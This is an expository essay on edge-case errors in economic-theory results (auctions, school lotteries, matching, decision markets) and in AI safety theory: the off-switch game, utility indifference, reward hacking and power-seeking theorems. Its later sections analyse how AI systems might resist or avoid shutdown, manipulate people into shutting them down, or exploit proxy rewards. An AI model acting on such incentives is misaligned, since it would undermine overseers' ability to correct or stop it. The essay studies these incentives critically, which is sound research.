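One of their examples contained an edge-case error. Each of two bidders privately knows a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. To each bidder, the item is worth 5 plus their own number minus four times the other bidder's. The 2002 paper claimed that a first-price auction for this item has no equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule that ignores the bidders' numbers. *Supplement to Corrigendum to “Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information”* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2004) credits Andreas Blume with a counterexample, an equilibrium in which bidder 1 wins every tie.

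In Blume's equilibrium, bidder 2 always bids 3.5. Bidder 1 therefore learns nothing about bidder 2's number from winning, and values the item, on average, at 3 plus its own number. If that number is at least 0.5, bidder 1 is willing to pay 3.5, so it bids 3.5 and wins the tie. Otherwise it bids slightly less and loses. Bidder 2 then wins exactly when bidder 1's number is below 0.5, which is when the item is worth most to bidder 2.

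Bidder 1's losing bids fall slightly as its number rises towards 0.5, and then its bid jumps to 3.5. This pattern deters bidder 2 from bidding a little less, because it would lose its most valuable wins first. The original proof assumed that if any equilibrium exists, there is also one in which a bidder never bids less when its number is higher. Jackson and colleagues took this assumption from a published proposition by Eric Maskin and John Riley, which Blume's example also refutes. Earlier working-paper versions of the proposition were correct because they covered only bidders with a positive probability of winning. A bidder that is certain to lose earns zero from every losing bid, so its bids need not rise with its number.

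The claim that the example auction has no equilibrium is true for every tie-breaking rule that gives both bidders some chance of winning a tie. To restore the claim for all rules that ignore the private numbers, Jackson and colleagues altered the auction so that, with a probability below 1/200, there are two items. When there are two, any increase in a bid raises the chance of getting one. Bidders are therefore no longer indifferent between losing bids, and the auction has no equilibrium under any of these rules.

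### Lotteries for school places

Matching theory studies how to pair members of two groups, such as students and schools. A matching is stable if no student and school both prefer each other to what they have. The standard method is deferred acceptance. Students apply to their first choices, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choices, and the process repeats until no student is rejected. If no ranking has ties, every student gets the best school they could get in any stable matching, and no student can gain by misreporting their preferences.

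Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009) note in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* that much of the earlier theory assumed strict rankings because it was applied to labour markets, where ties seemed a "knife-edge" phenomenon. New York City, whose high school admissions they helped redesign in 2003–04, places more than 90,000 students a year, and at least some of its schools rank groups of applicants as equal. A lottery can put tied students in order so that deferred acceptance can run as before. The result is still stable and students still have no reason to misreport their preferences, but they may no longer get the best available matching.

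An example from the paper, with names added, shows how this happens. Three schools, East, West and North, have one place each. Dana prefers West, then East, then North. Eli and Fay both prefer East, then West, then North. West ranks Eli first, then Dana, then Fay. North ranks Fay first, then Dana, then Eli. East ranks all three equally, and its lottery puts Dana first, then Fay, then Eli.

1. Dana applies to West, and Eli and Fay apply to East. East keeps Fay because of the lottery and rejects Eli.
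2. Eli applies to West, which prefers Eli and rejects Dana.
3. Dana applies to East, which now rejects Fay because of the lottery.
4. Fay applies to West, which rejects her, and ends up at North.

Dana is now at East and Eli at West, and each would rather have the other's place. If they swapped, both would have their first choice and Fay would be no worse off. The new matching would also be stable, since East doesn't really prefer Fay to Eli and West ranks Dana above Fay. Deferred acceptance misses this matching because it treats the lottery order as East's real preference.

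In 2008, Aytek Erdil and Haluk Ergin published a procedure that starts from the lottery result and makes such swaps until no stable improvement remains. They also showed that no method that always reaches this point can make it safe for every student to report preferences honestly. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues proved the stronger result that, for any given tie-breaking rule, no method under which students can safely be honest improves on deferred acceptance with that rule, even if the method makes only some of the possible improvements.

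Dana's case shows why. Suppose she really prefers North to East, so that her order is West, North, East. Deferred acceptance then sends her to North, Eli to West and Fay to East. No swap is possible, because Eli would trade only for East, and Fay, who has East, already has her first choice. But if Dana pretends to prefer East to North, she gets East and can then swap it for West. A method that carries out swaps therefore rewards students for asking for places they don't want but can trade.

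Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues estimated the size of these effects from the preferences that eighth-grade students submitted in 2006–07, averaging over 250 random lotteries. After deferred acceptance with a single lottery, about 1,488 students, or 1.9 percent, could have moved to a school they preferred without harming any other student or making the matching unstable. Such moves were possible in all 250 lotteries. If stability didn't matter, about 4,297 more students, or 5.5 percent, could have gained. But nearly 35,000 students would then have had a reason to object, because each would have preferred a school that had admitted someone it ranked below them. The same calculations for Boston showed negligible losses. All these estimates depend on students submitting the same preferences under a different method, which is doubtful given Dana's incentive to lie.

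The design of the lottery also mattered. City officials thought it fairer to draw a new number for each student at every school, but the researchers suggested giving each student one number for all schools. In the simulations, the single lottery gave about 32,105 students their first choice, compared with 29,850 under separate lotteries, but it also left about 187 more students without a place. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues proved that whenever separate lotteries produce a matching that no single lottery could have produced, some students could do better without making anyone else worse off. The city chose the single lottery after seeing similar calculations based on real applications.

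### A missing condition in matching with contracts

In 2005 John Hatfield and Paul Milgrom generalised matching theory to cover the terms of a match as well as the partners. In their model, doctors and hospitals sign contracts that can specify terms such as wages. They argued that a stable set of contracts always exists if each hospital treats contracts as substitutes, which means that a hospital that rejects a contract still rejects it when more contracts become available.

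Aygün and Sönmez (2013), in *Matching with Contracts: Comment*, showed that this result and several others need another condition, which Hatfield and Milgrom had assumed without stating it. The condition, called the irrelevance of rejected contracts, is that a hospital's choice from a menu doesn't change when a contract it rejected is removed.

A hospital with a three-member hiring committee can violate it. Suppose three candidates, a, b and c, all want the job, and each has one possible contract. The members rank the candidates as follows.

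| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | b | a | c |
| Member 2 | c | b | a |
| Member 3 | a | c | b |

The committee hires a candidate who applies alone and decides between two by majority vote. It therefore picks b over a, c over b, and a over c. If all three apply, each gets one vote, so the committee hires nobody.

The hospital satisfies the substitutes condition, because it rejects all three applicants from the full menu, including everyone it rejects from any pair. But it violates the irrelevance condition. It rejects c from the full menu, yet if c withdraws, it hires b instead of nobody.

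No outcome is stable. If the hospital employs a, then b can apply and the committee will switch to b. Similarly, c displaces b and a displaces c. If the post is empty, the hospital and any one candidate would both gain by signing a contract. The hospital can't employ two or three candidates, because it never chooses that many. Deferred acceptance fails too, because all three apply at once, the hospital rejects them all, and the post stays empty even though any of them could have filled it.

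The gap was easy to miss because irrelevance of rejected contracts holds automatically if the hospital strictly ranks all sets of contracts and always picks the best available one. Removing a contract outside the best set doesn't change which set is best. In an earlier working paper, Aygün and Sönmez trace the problem to an ambiguity about whether the model starts from such rankings or from the hospitals' choices. If it starts from choices, the theorems need that condition as an explicit hypothesis. Aygün and Sönmez consider this the cleaner repair. Starting from rankings also saves the theorems but makes their statements less transparent.

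The added hypothesis is a mild assumption for a hospital with a fixed ranking. If a hospital decides by majority vote, the hypothesis may be false, and a stable outcome is then no longer guaranteed. A hospital that is indifferent between candidates a and b can also violate the hypothesis, for instance by breaking the tie in favour of a when three candidates apply but in favour of b when only a and b do.

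A later paper, published in 2010 by Hatfield and Fuhito Kojima, replaced the substitutes condition with weaker ones but also omitted irrelevance of rejected contracts. Aygün and Sönmez, in *The Importance of Irrelevance of Rejected Contracts in Matching*, found that all but one of the 2010 paper's theorems fail without it if the model starts from choices. Şahin, in *Kümülatif Teklif Süreci Ne Zaman Bir Tahsisat Üretir?*, studied a method in which hospitals choose from all the offers they have ever received. Under the 2010 paper's weaker conditions, and without irrelevance of rejected contracts, the method may not even produce a feasible set of contracts.

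Hatfield and Milgrom also made an unrelated error in the 2005 paper. They claimed that if one hospital violates the substitutes condition, there are always preferences for the other participants that leave no stable outcome. Hatfield and Kojima (2008), in another comment titled *Matching with Contracts*, showed that this isn't true in general.

### Markets that forecast the result of each option

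In one common kind of prediction market, experts take turns revising a public forecast, and each is paid according to how much their revision improved it. The payment can use the quadratic score, which is twice the probability the forecast gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. Under this rule, experts maximise their expected score only by reporting what they believe.

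Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that decision makers could run one such market for each option, choose an option based on the forecasts, and cancel the markets for the others. As with the agent that never takes the ten-dollar bill, nobody finds out what the rejected options would have led to. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which this makes lying profitable. A company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only 1/3.

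If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the expert instead gives the honest 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The false wind forecast is never scored, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company then has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of the 2/5 it would have had with wind.

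Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule prevents dishonest forecasts if a company always takes the option with the best forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, extended the result by showing that a payment rule can make honesty strictly the best policy if and only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are.

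To see why every option needs a positive probability of being chosen, suppose that the company will certainly not choose solar, and that two experts agree about wind but disagree about solar. Any given report then has the same expected payment for both experts, because only the outcome of wind can affect the payment. If one expert's honest report has an expected payment at least as high as the other's, the other expert loses nothing in expectation by submitting that report instead. No payment rule can therefore make both experts strictly prefer to be honest. A flat fee of $5 for every report meets the weaker requirement that nobody gains by lying, but it pays the same for honest and dishonest reports.

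Giving every option a positive probability is also sufficient, because the company can divide each score by the probability of the option it took. If that option had a one in ten chance of being chosen, the score is multiplied by ten, so experts can't gain by changing which option the company is likely to choose. The table compares the expert's expected earnings under the two schemes.

| Expert's report | Company takes the best forecast, ordinary scores | Company randomises, scores divided by probability |
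|---|---|---|
| Honest about both | 0 | 0.22 |
| Claims wind has no chance | 0.22 | −0.10 |

In the right-hand column, the expert loses 0.32 on average from the false wind forecast, which outweighs the 0.22 from solar. These figures are the same whatever positive probabilities the company uses.

Like an agent that explores at random, the company will sometimes take the worse option. If it chooses solar one time in ten, its overall chance of profit falls by less than one percentage point. Making the bad option rarer raises the possible payments. The expert's correction to the solar forecast earns 2/3 if solar makes a loss, and the company divides this by its probability of choosing solar. It would therefore have to pay about 6.7 if that probability were 10 percent, and about 67 if it were 1 percent. If solar made a profit instead, the expert would owe the same amount. Chen and colleagues show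 that the company's worst-case loss has no upper limit as the probability of an option approaches zero. With a budget of 20, the company would have to choose solar with a probability of at least 1/30 to cover this payment.

The company also has to keep its promise to randomise. Once the market has shown that wind is better, the company has a strong reason to ignore a random draw that selects solar. Experts who expect this will treat solar as having no chance of being chosen, and they will again have an incentive to lie. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the required behaviour is "simply not credible" for a manager who wants to hire the faster of two developers, and they think practical decision markets will probably need a more credible design.

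One way to avoid randomising, described in their 2014 paper, is to ask a single expert to recommend an option without forecasting the results of each. A company that wants to maximise expected profit could give the expert a fixed share of the resulting profit or loss, so the expert does best by recommending the option with the highest expected profit. The company can then always follow the advice, but it gives up the separate forecasts and the chance to combine the knowledge of many experts.

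## Arguments that an AI system will accept being switched off

An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can usually achieve more by running than by stopping. Theorists have tried to remove this reason in two ways. One is to make the system unsure what people want, so that it treats a human's decision to stop it as useful information. The other is to adjust its rewards so that it expects the same total whether or not anyone stops it. The second method is designed to leave the system with no reason either to allow a shutdown or to prevent one, and the first has the same result in some limiting cases.

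### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and it knows only how likely each value of U is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows U, either allows the action or switches the robot off.

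A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. A robot that doesn't ask can do no better than max(E[U], 0), where E stands for the average. The robot's gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The expected gain from waiting is never negative, because a choice made with knowledge of U is at least as good on average as one made without it. Suppose U is 2 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Waiting yields 1.8 on average and acting yields 1.7, so the gain is 0.1, which comes from the one-in-ten chance of preventing a loss of 1. In this model, asking does not reduce the payoff. If it reduced the payoff by more than 0.1, the robot would act without asking.

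If the robot is sure that U is positive, then E[max(U, 0)] equals E[U] and the gain is zero. If it is sure that U is negative, waiting and switching itself off both yield zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore prove a strictly positive gain only for a robot that gives some probability to U > 0 and some to U < 0. Any other robot is indifferent, so it may defer but need not.

"The Off-Switch Game" states that if the robot is certain of U, the utility of its proposed action, then waiting for the human's decision is optimal if and only if the human is rational. This fails at U = 0, where every choice earns zero, so waiting is optimal however the human behaves. The error is harmless because assuming that U is not zero fixes it.

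A more serious limitation is that the averages use the robot's own beliefs. A robot that wrongly gives zero probability to U being negative will calculate a gain of zero, even if the human could prevent real harm. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function 10 percent of the time. In half of those cases the robot causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the average is negative whatever instructions the human gives. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it, because the faulty reward function gives it no reason to obey.

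### Human error, private information and the cost of asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. To model human error, they assumed a bell-shaped distribution for U and a particular formula for how often people make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any distribution. In its model, waiting is better than acting if the expected harm the human prevents exceeds the expected benefit the human mistakenly blocks. If the human in the example above errs with probability q, the harm prevented is 0.1(1 − q) and the benefit blocked is 1.8q, so the robot acts without waiting once the human errs more than about 5 percent of the time.

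Wängberg and colleagues count U = 0 as positive, on the grounds that nobody cares what happens in that case. But their formula uses a single error rate for all U ≥ 0, so this convention can change the result. Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.45, 0 with probability 0.45 and −1 with probability 0.1, and the human allows only actions worth more than zero. Waiting is worth 4.5 on average and acting 4.4, so the robot should wait. Under the convention, stopping an action worth 0 counts as an error, so the human's error rate is 0.5 for non-negative actions, which are worth 5 on average. The formula therefore gives waiting a value of only 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.25, and the robot acts. Averaging the value of the actions the human actually allows, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did, avoids this mistake.

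*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the earlier assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In its main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which type of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it earns zero.

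| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, while the human still approves only on version 2.0. No other plan does as well, even though the human is rational and both want the same result. In a variant with three versions, telling the human the exact version number makes the assistant ask less often.

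Garber and colleagues prove a weaker form of the original result. If the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, there is an optimal plan in which the assistant always asks. If the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, there is an optimal plan in which it never asks. When both have seen the same things, both statements apply, so always asking and never asking are equally good. In their introduction, they write that a rational AI "always defers to a more informed human", which is more than they prove, because an assistant that never asks does equally well if the action is good in every case.

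Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a robot that learns a human's values from a list of stated preferences. They find that if the human is error-prone, the robot defers only when it is uncertain about those values. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of those values never deferred.

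They also conclude that a robot dealing with a rational human "will never disable the off-switch". But if the robot is certain of the human's values, they have shown only that no option is better than deferring, which leaves room for a tie. They then show that any cost of sending messages breaks the tie, so deferring is no longer optimal for that robot.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider options that the human cannot compare. If the human can't tell two options apart because their values are close, the model subtracts a small penalty for the imprecise answer. A robot that already knows the values then does better by not asking. If the human judges by several conflicting standards, an uncertain robot never finds an option that is better by every standard than deferring to a rational human. But there may be other options that nothing beats by every standard, and the robot may then choose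 any of them instead of deferring.

The argument still shows that a robot gains from asking the human when three conditions hold: the robot thinks its action might be harmful, the human is sufficiently reliable and well informed, and the net benefit the robot expects from the human's decision is greater than the loss from asking. It doesn't follow that the robot will always defer, or that it will defer more to a better-informed human.

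### Indifference by design

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts from a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. Indifference is meant to remove the AI's reason to interfere. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses a simple version in which an agent acts, programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent receives its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a separate shutdown utility if somebody does.

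The payoff for shutting down, c, is hard to set. Suppose the agent's usual plan earns 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.2. A second plan earns 9 and lowers that chance to 0.1. The usual plan is worth 8 + 0.2c and the second 8.1 + 0.1c, so the agent switches to the second plan if c is below 1. A third plan earns 9 and raises the chance of a press to 0.4, and the agent prefers it to the usual plan if c is above 13. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise in general when c is too low or too high. In their simple model, they set c to the most the agent could earn if nobody pressed the button, which is 10 in this example.

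A more general method calculates the compensation separately for each policy. Let q be the chance of a press under a policy, N the average normal utility given that nobody presses the button, and S the average shutdown utility given that somebody does. If the agent receives an extra N − S whenever somebody presses the button, its expected total is

(1 − q)N + q(S + N − S) = N.

The chance of a press has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it.

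The calculation conditions on both "pressed" and "not pressed". If a policy makes a press certain, N is 0/0, and if it rules out a press, S is 0/0. The agent has to score every policy to compare them, so both events need positive probability under every policy, including those it rejects. When a press is impossible, a programmer might drop the undefined term because it is multiplied by zero. The policy then scores N regardless of how the agent would respond to a press, so the calculation doesn't determine what the agent would do if somebody pressed the button after all. Similarly, if an incumbent firm is certain no rival will enter, all its plans for responding to a rival score the same.

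Even when all the terms are defined, a successful argument shows only that the agent is indifferent to shutdown. Two policies with N = 10 score the same even if one has a 20 percent chance of ending in shutdown and the other has a 90 percent chance. If a side payment raises N to 10.001 for one of them, the agent chooses that one, regardless of how it changes the chance of a press. Carey shows the same sensitivity in a version where the agent can avoid the point at which the human could stop it. The agent accepts shutdown if avoiding that point makes it slightly worse off, and avoids shutdown if doing so makes it slightly better off.

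With no side payment, the agent's choice depends on a tie-breaking rule. Carey considers having the agent defer to the human whenever it is indifferent. But an agent that is always compensated for shutting down is indifferent whenever it could shut down, so it would ask for instructions every time, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

Carey and Everitt (2023) proved in *Human Control* that, given a suitable shutdown utility and four further conditions, the method ensures that the agent shuts down whenever a human asks and that the human asks whenever necessary.

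- Whenever the agent's first decision is the best one for its normal task, assuming nobody asks it to shut down, the human remains vigilant. This means that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse on average than stopping.
- After any such decision, the agent can still obey a request.
- Under every policy, a request and the absence of one both have positive probability.
- Under every policy, shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero for the human.

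Carey and Everitt describe the first condition as a bridging assumption. It is also the hardest to accept, because it assumes that an indifferent agent leaves human judgement intact, which is much of what a safety argument would need to show.

The positive-probability condition is easier to remove. In causal indifference, a variant Taylor proposed in 2016, the agent scores each policy in two imagined worlds, one where a human requests shutdown and one where nobody does. Both scores exist even if a request has probability zero. Carey and Everitt show that this variant also weakens the second condition, requiring only that some policy can obey. For the original method, they guarantee only that the agent never fails to shut down after receiving a request, which is vacuously true if nobody ever asks. The causal version has the stronger guarantee that the agent would shut down if somebody did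 ask. However, it still needs the bridging assumption, and it leaves the agent indifferent between policies that differ only in how likely a request is.

### Do the proposed repairs remove the edge case?

One repair is to penalise the agent for misleading its programmers or blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues reject this because the agent still has a reason to resist, and so has an incentive to look for ways of resisting that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. The safety argument can then fail because of a gap in that definition, rather than a tie in the payoffs.

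If the aim is an agent with no stake in whether it is switched off, making it prefer shutdown by some margin also fails, because that preference gives it a reason to cause its own shutdown. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) still defends building systems whose goal is to be shut down, and argues that their incentive to manipulate people into shutting them down is not so serious a problem.

Designers can instead reward the agent for waiting, whatever the human then decides. In the off-switch example, a bonus of 0.5 for waiting raises the largest penalty for asking that the robot will accept from 0.1 to 0.6. The bonus replaces the tie with a margin, but the margin has to exceed anything the robot could lose by waiting. If the action is certainly worth 20 and the human wrongly stops it 5 percent of the time, waiting loses 1 on average, which is more than the bonus.

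Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses this by limiting how much is at stake. The agent has five scores, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. Nayebi calls the ordering lexicographic, but the agent maximises a weighted sum whose weights are far enough apart that lower priorities can't outweigh higher ones.

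Suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10, the impact score is 0 or −1, and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting scores 1 and acting without approval scores −1, so changing from acting to waiting gains 2 × 43 = 86. The change loses at most 44 on truthfulness, 21 on impact and 20 on the task, a total of 85, so waiting has a higher total score by at least 1.

Nayebi concludes that every optimal policy waits after every observation. The proof shows that any policy with a positive probability of acting without approval can be improved, so it doesn't cover what the agent does after an observation with probability zero. Requiring the best choice after every observation, including those with probability zero, is enough to close this gap, and sequential equilibrium does require this. Waiting is then always the best choice, because it is better than acting without approval by at least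 1 whatever the agent believes.

The impact score is harder to repair. Its weight must be large enough that even the smallest harmful impact outweighs any gain on the task. Nayebi assumes that the score takes finitely many values, so there is a smallest harmful impact. If harmful impacts can be arbitrarily close to zero, no finite weight is enough.

Nayebi also allows for errors in learning the scores and in planning. With the weights above, the probability of a safety failure is at most about 2.3 times a combined measure of error. A combined error of 0.01 limits that probability to about 2.3 percent, but at about 0.43 the limit is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

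The guarantee for repeated decisions requires each margin to exceed a bound on everything the agent might gain or lose later. The impact margin is always smaller than the impact weight, while the bound is more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight. Here γ is the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. The impact margin can therefore exceed the bound only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must care very little about the future. Nayebi suggests capping rewards when γ is too large for the weights alone to meet the requirement.

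Another result is that the human benefits overall if the combined error is small enough. Nayebi describes this result as meaningful whenever g ≥ B, where B is the highest possible task score in a round and g is the lowest average task score in any round without a safety failure. But an average can't exceed the maximum, so the condition holds only when g = B, and the permitted error is then zero.

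## Arguments about reward functions that rest on "most" or "almost all"

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system to score well under a reward function and produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Designers seldom know in advance which policy a system will learn, so theorists often make general claims, such as that most reward functions favour staying switched on or that almost no policies are safe. Whether these claims are true depends on what the theorist counts and how they treat ties.

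### Proxy rewards that never mislead

Designers who can't write down exactly what they want have to reward a proxy instead. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimising a proxy is safe. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in strictly the opposite order to the true reward. An unhackable proxy may rank two policies equally when the true reward does not, but it never reverses their order.

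In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot simply picks which rooms to clean, the proxy is unhackable. This depends on a tie in the true reward, which is the same for a clean attic as for a clean kitchen, while the proxy ranks the attic higher. If the true reward for a clean kitchen were 1.01, the proxy would be hackable.

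Letting the robot randomise has the same effect. A robot that cleans only the attic half the time, and nothing the other half, averages 0.5 on both rewards. One that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the set of policies contains an open set, meaning it includes some randomising policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one is trivial and scores every policy the same. The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies that score within some small distance of the best.

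They also proved that on a finite set of policies, such as those that never randomise, every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their theorem requires only that at least two policies differ in their visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the visit counts don't all lie on one line.

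The smallest case the original wording allows is a counterexample, because two points always lie on a line. Suppose the robot must clean only the attic or only the kitchen, and the true reward is higher for the attic.

- A proxy that also prefers the attic ranks the policies identically.
- A proxy that prefers the kitchen is hackable.
- A proxy that values them equally is trivial.

Adding policies doesn't help if they stay on the line. Suppose the robot cleans the attic with probability p and the kitchen otherwise, where p can be 0, 0.3 or 1. If the rewards for the attic and kitchen are a and k, a policy is worth k + p(a − k). As p increases, this value can only rise, fall or stay constant, so there are still only the same three cases.

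The original proof gradually changes the true reward into its exact opposite and stops when the first strict preference becomes a tie. The reward at that point is the proxy, provided it isn't trivial. Skalse and colleagues argued that the set of trivial rewards has at least two dimensions fewer than the whole space, so some path avoids it. But a reward is trivial if all policies have the same value, whatever that value is. With two policies this is a single equation, so the set has only one dimension fewer than the whole space. It divides the space in two, and every path from the true reward to its opposite has to cross it. If the visit counts are not collinear, triviality imposes two independent equations and a path can avoid the trivial rewards.

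*Imperfect World Models* describes the omission as a minor oversight, which seems right for this theorem, since three policies that aren't on a line are enough. The same miscount has a larger effect on another theorem in the 2022 paper, which gives a test for whether a reward has a non-trivial simplification, a proxy that turns some strict preferences into ties and keeps all existing ties. The paper's example environment with two states and two actions provides a counterexample. One reward there gives the four non-random policies values of 1, 1, 3 and 5, and the test implies that a non-trivial simplification exists. But the visit counts mean that whenever the first two values are equal, the third must be halfway between that shared value and the fourth, so any further tie makes all four equal. The test requires one quantity to be at least 2 below another, and changing the 2 to a 3 repairs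 it.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". They also acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. A proxy counts as hackable even if it reverses only a tiny difference between two policies that no training process would produce.

Asking only about disagreements above a margin is more useful. *Imperfect World Models* studies agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment, and proves that the impossibility result for open sets also applies to such models. It then counts a disagreement only if the two models rank different policies higher, each by more than a margin ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two models never differ by more than 0.01 in the probability of any event at the next step. Disagreements larger than 1 are then impossible if the agent effectively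 plans no more than 11 steps ahead, a horizon at which a policy can earn at most 11 in total. With any longer horizon, disagreements larger than 1 occur in some environments.

### What "most reward functions" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments where an agent can shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid doing so. "Most" here refers to rearrangements rather than probabilities. For any reward function, we can list all the different functions we get by moving its values around among the states. Option A beats option B for most reward functions if, whichever function we start from, at least as many functions on the list strictly favour A as strictly favour B.

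For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. It maximises its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters. The table shows the number of rearrangements for each of four sets of values.

| Values of the three final states | Different arrangements | Staying on strictly better | Shutdown strictly better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
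| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Staying on passes the test in every row, including the last, where the count is 0 to 0. In the third row, the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown in only one of three arrangements. If the values are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and staying on is best with probability 2/3.

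Ties are easy to mishandle. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) correctly explains the definition as "at least as many", but the accompanying formula requires strictly more. The last row doesn't satisfy that formula, so the theorem would be false under it. Thorstad's criticisms of the theorem don't depend on this mistake.

### Vases, one-way streets and random ghosts

Turner also suggested that an agent crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. In an online discussion, a critic objected that a reward function indifferent to the vase gives the agent no reason to spare it. And for every reward function that favours an intact vase, swapping "intact" and "broken" gives one that favours breaking it. Turner replied that an agent that spares the vase can still break it later, so the claim should be only that most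 agents won't break it immediately.

In the simplest version, with just two final states, the answer depends on a tie. An agent that wants the vase broken and cares only about its long-run average reward doesn't mind whether it breaks the vase now or later. One arrangement therefore strictly favours sparing the vase for now, and none strictly favours breaking it at once. If the agent that wants the vase broken discounts future rewards even slightly, it prefers to break the vase now, and the count becomes 1 to 1. Turner's definition is still satisfied, but it is also satisfied with the two options reversed.

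The case for sparing the vase is stronger if an intact vase could end up in either of two places. A sufficiently patient agent then strictly prefers to spare it in four of the six arrangements of three different values.

The critic's next example had five states in a line, where the agent can stay put or move forward and the last state is shutdown. Staying in the first state keeps the most options open. But if the states all have different rewards, staying there forever is best in only a fifth of the ways to arrange those rewards, so moving on is optimal for most reward functions. Turner answered that going all the way to shutdown is optimal for only a fifth of them, and that the theorem about optimal actions doesn't apply to the first step. The theorem requires the two actions to lead to separate sets of final states, whereas here the agent can reach the later states either way. Turner agreed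 that the paper should explain this condition better.

The street example shows that keeping options open is not always optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives a formal example. It measures power by how well an agent can do on average across many possible rewards. One action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability only 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

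The theorems also require the smaller set of options to match part of the larger set exactly, and randomness can break the match. The critic imagined a game of Pac-Man in which one ghost moves at random. Dying at once leads to a known final screen, but a player who survives can't guarantee reaching any particular final screen.

In the example with two rooms, suppose an agent that heads for one room ends up in the other 1 percent of the time, while shutdown always works. The two rooms and shutdown are worth 1, 0.995 and 0 in some order. If shutdown is worth 0.995, it is the best choice, because the agent can get at most 0.99 on average by staying on. Shutdown is also best when it is worth 1, so it wins in four of the six arrangements and the claim about "most" reward functions is false. If the three values are instead independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, the chance that shutdown is best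 rises only from 33.3 to 33.7 percent, so the tendency the theorem describes hardly changes, even though the theorem needs the exact match.

### Who chooses the reward function?

Thorstad's main objection is that counting rearrangements ignores the people who design the system. Suppose someone can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values of these actions favour an action other than helping, but nobody concludes that a reasonably moral person is likely to harm her.

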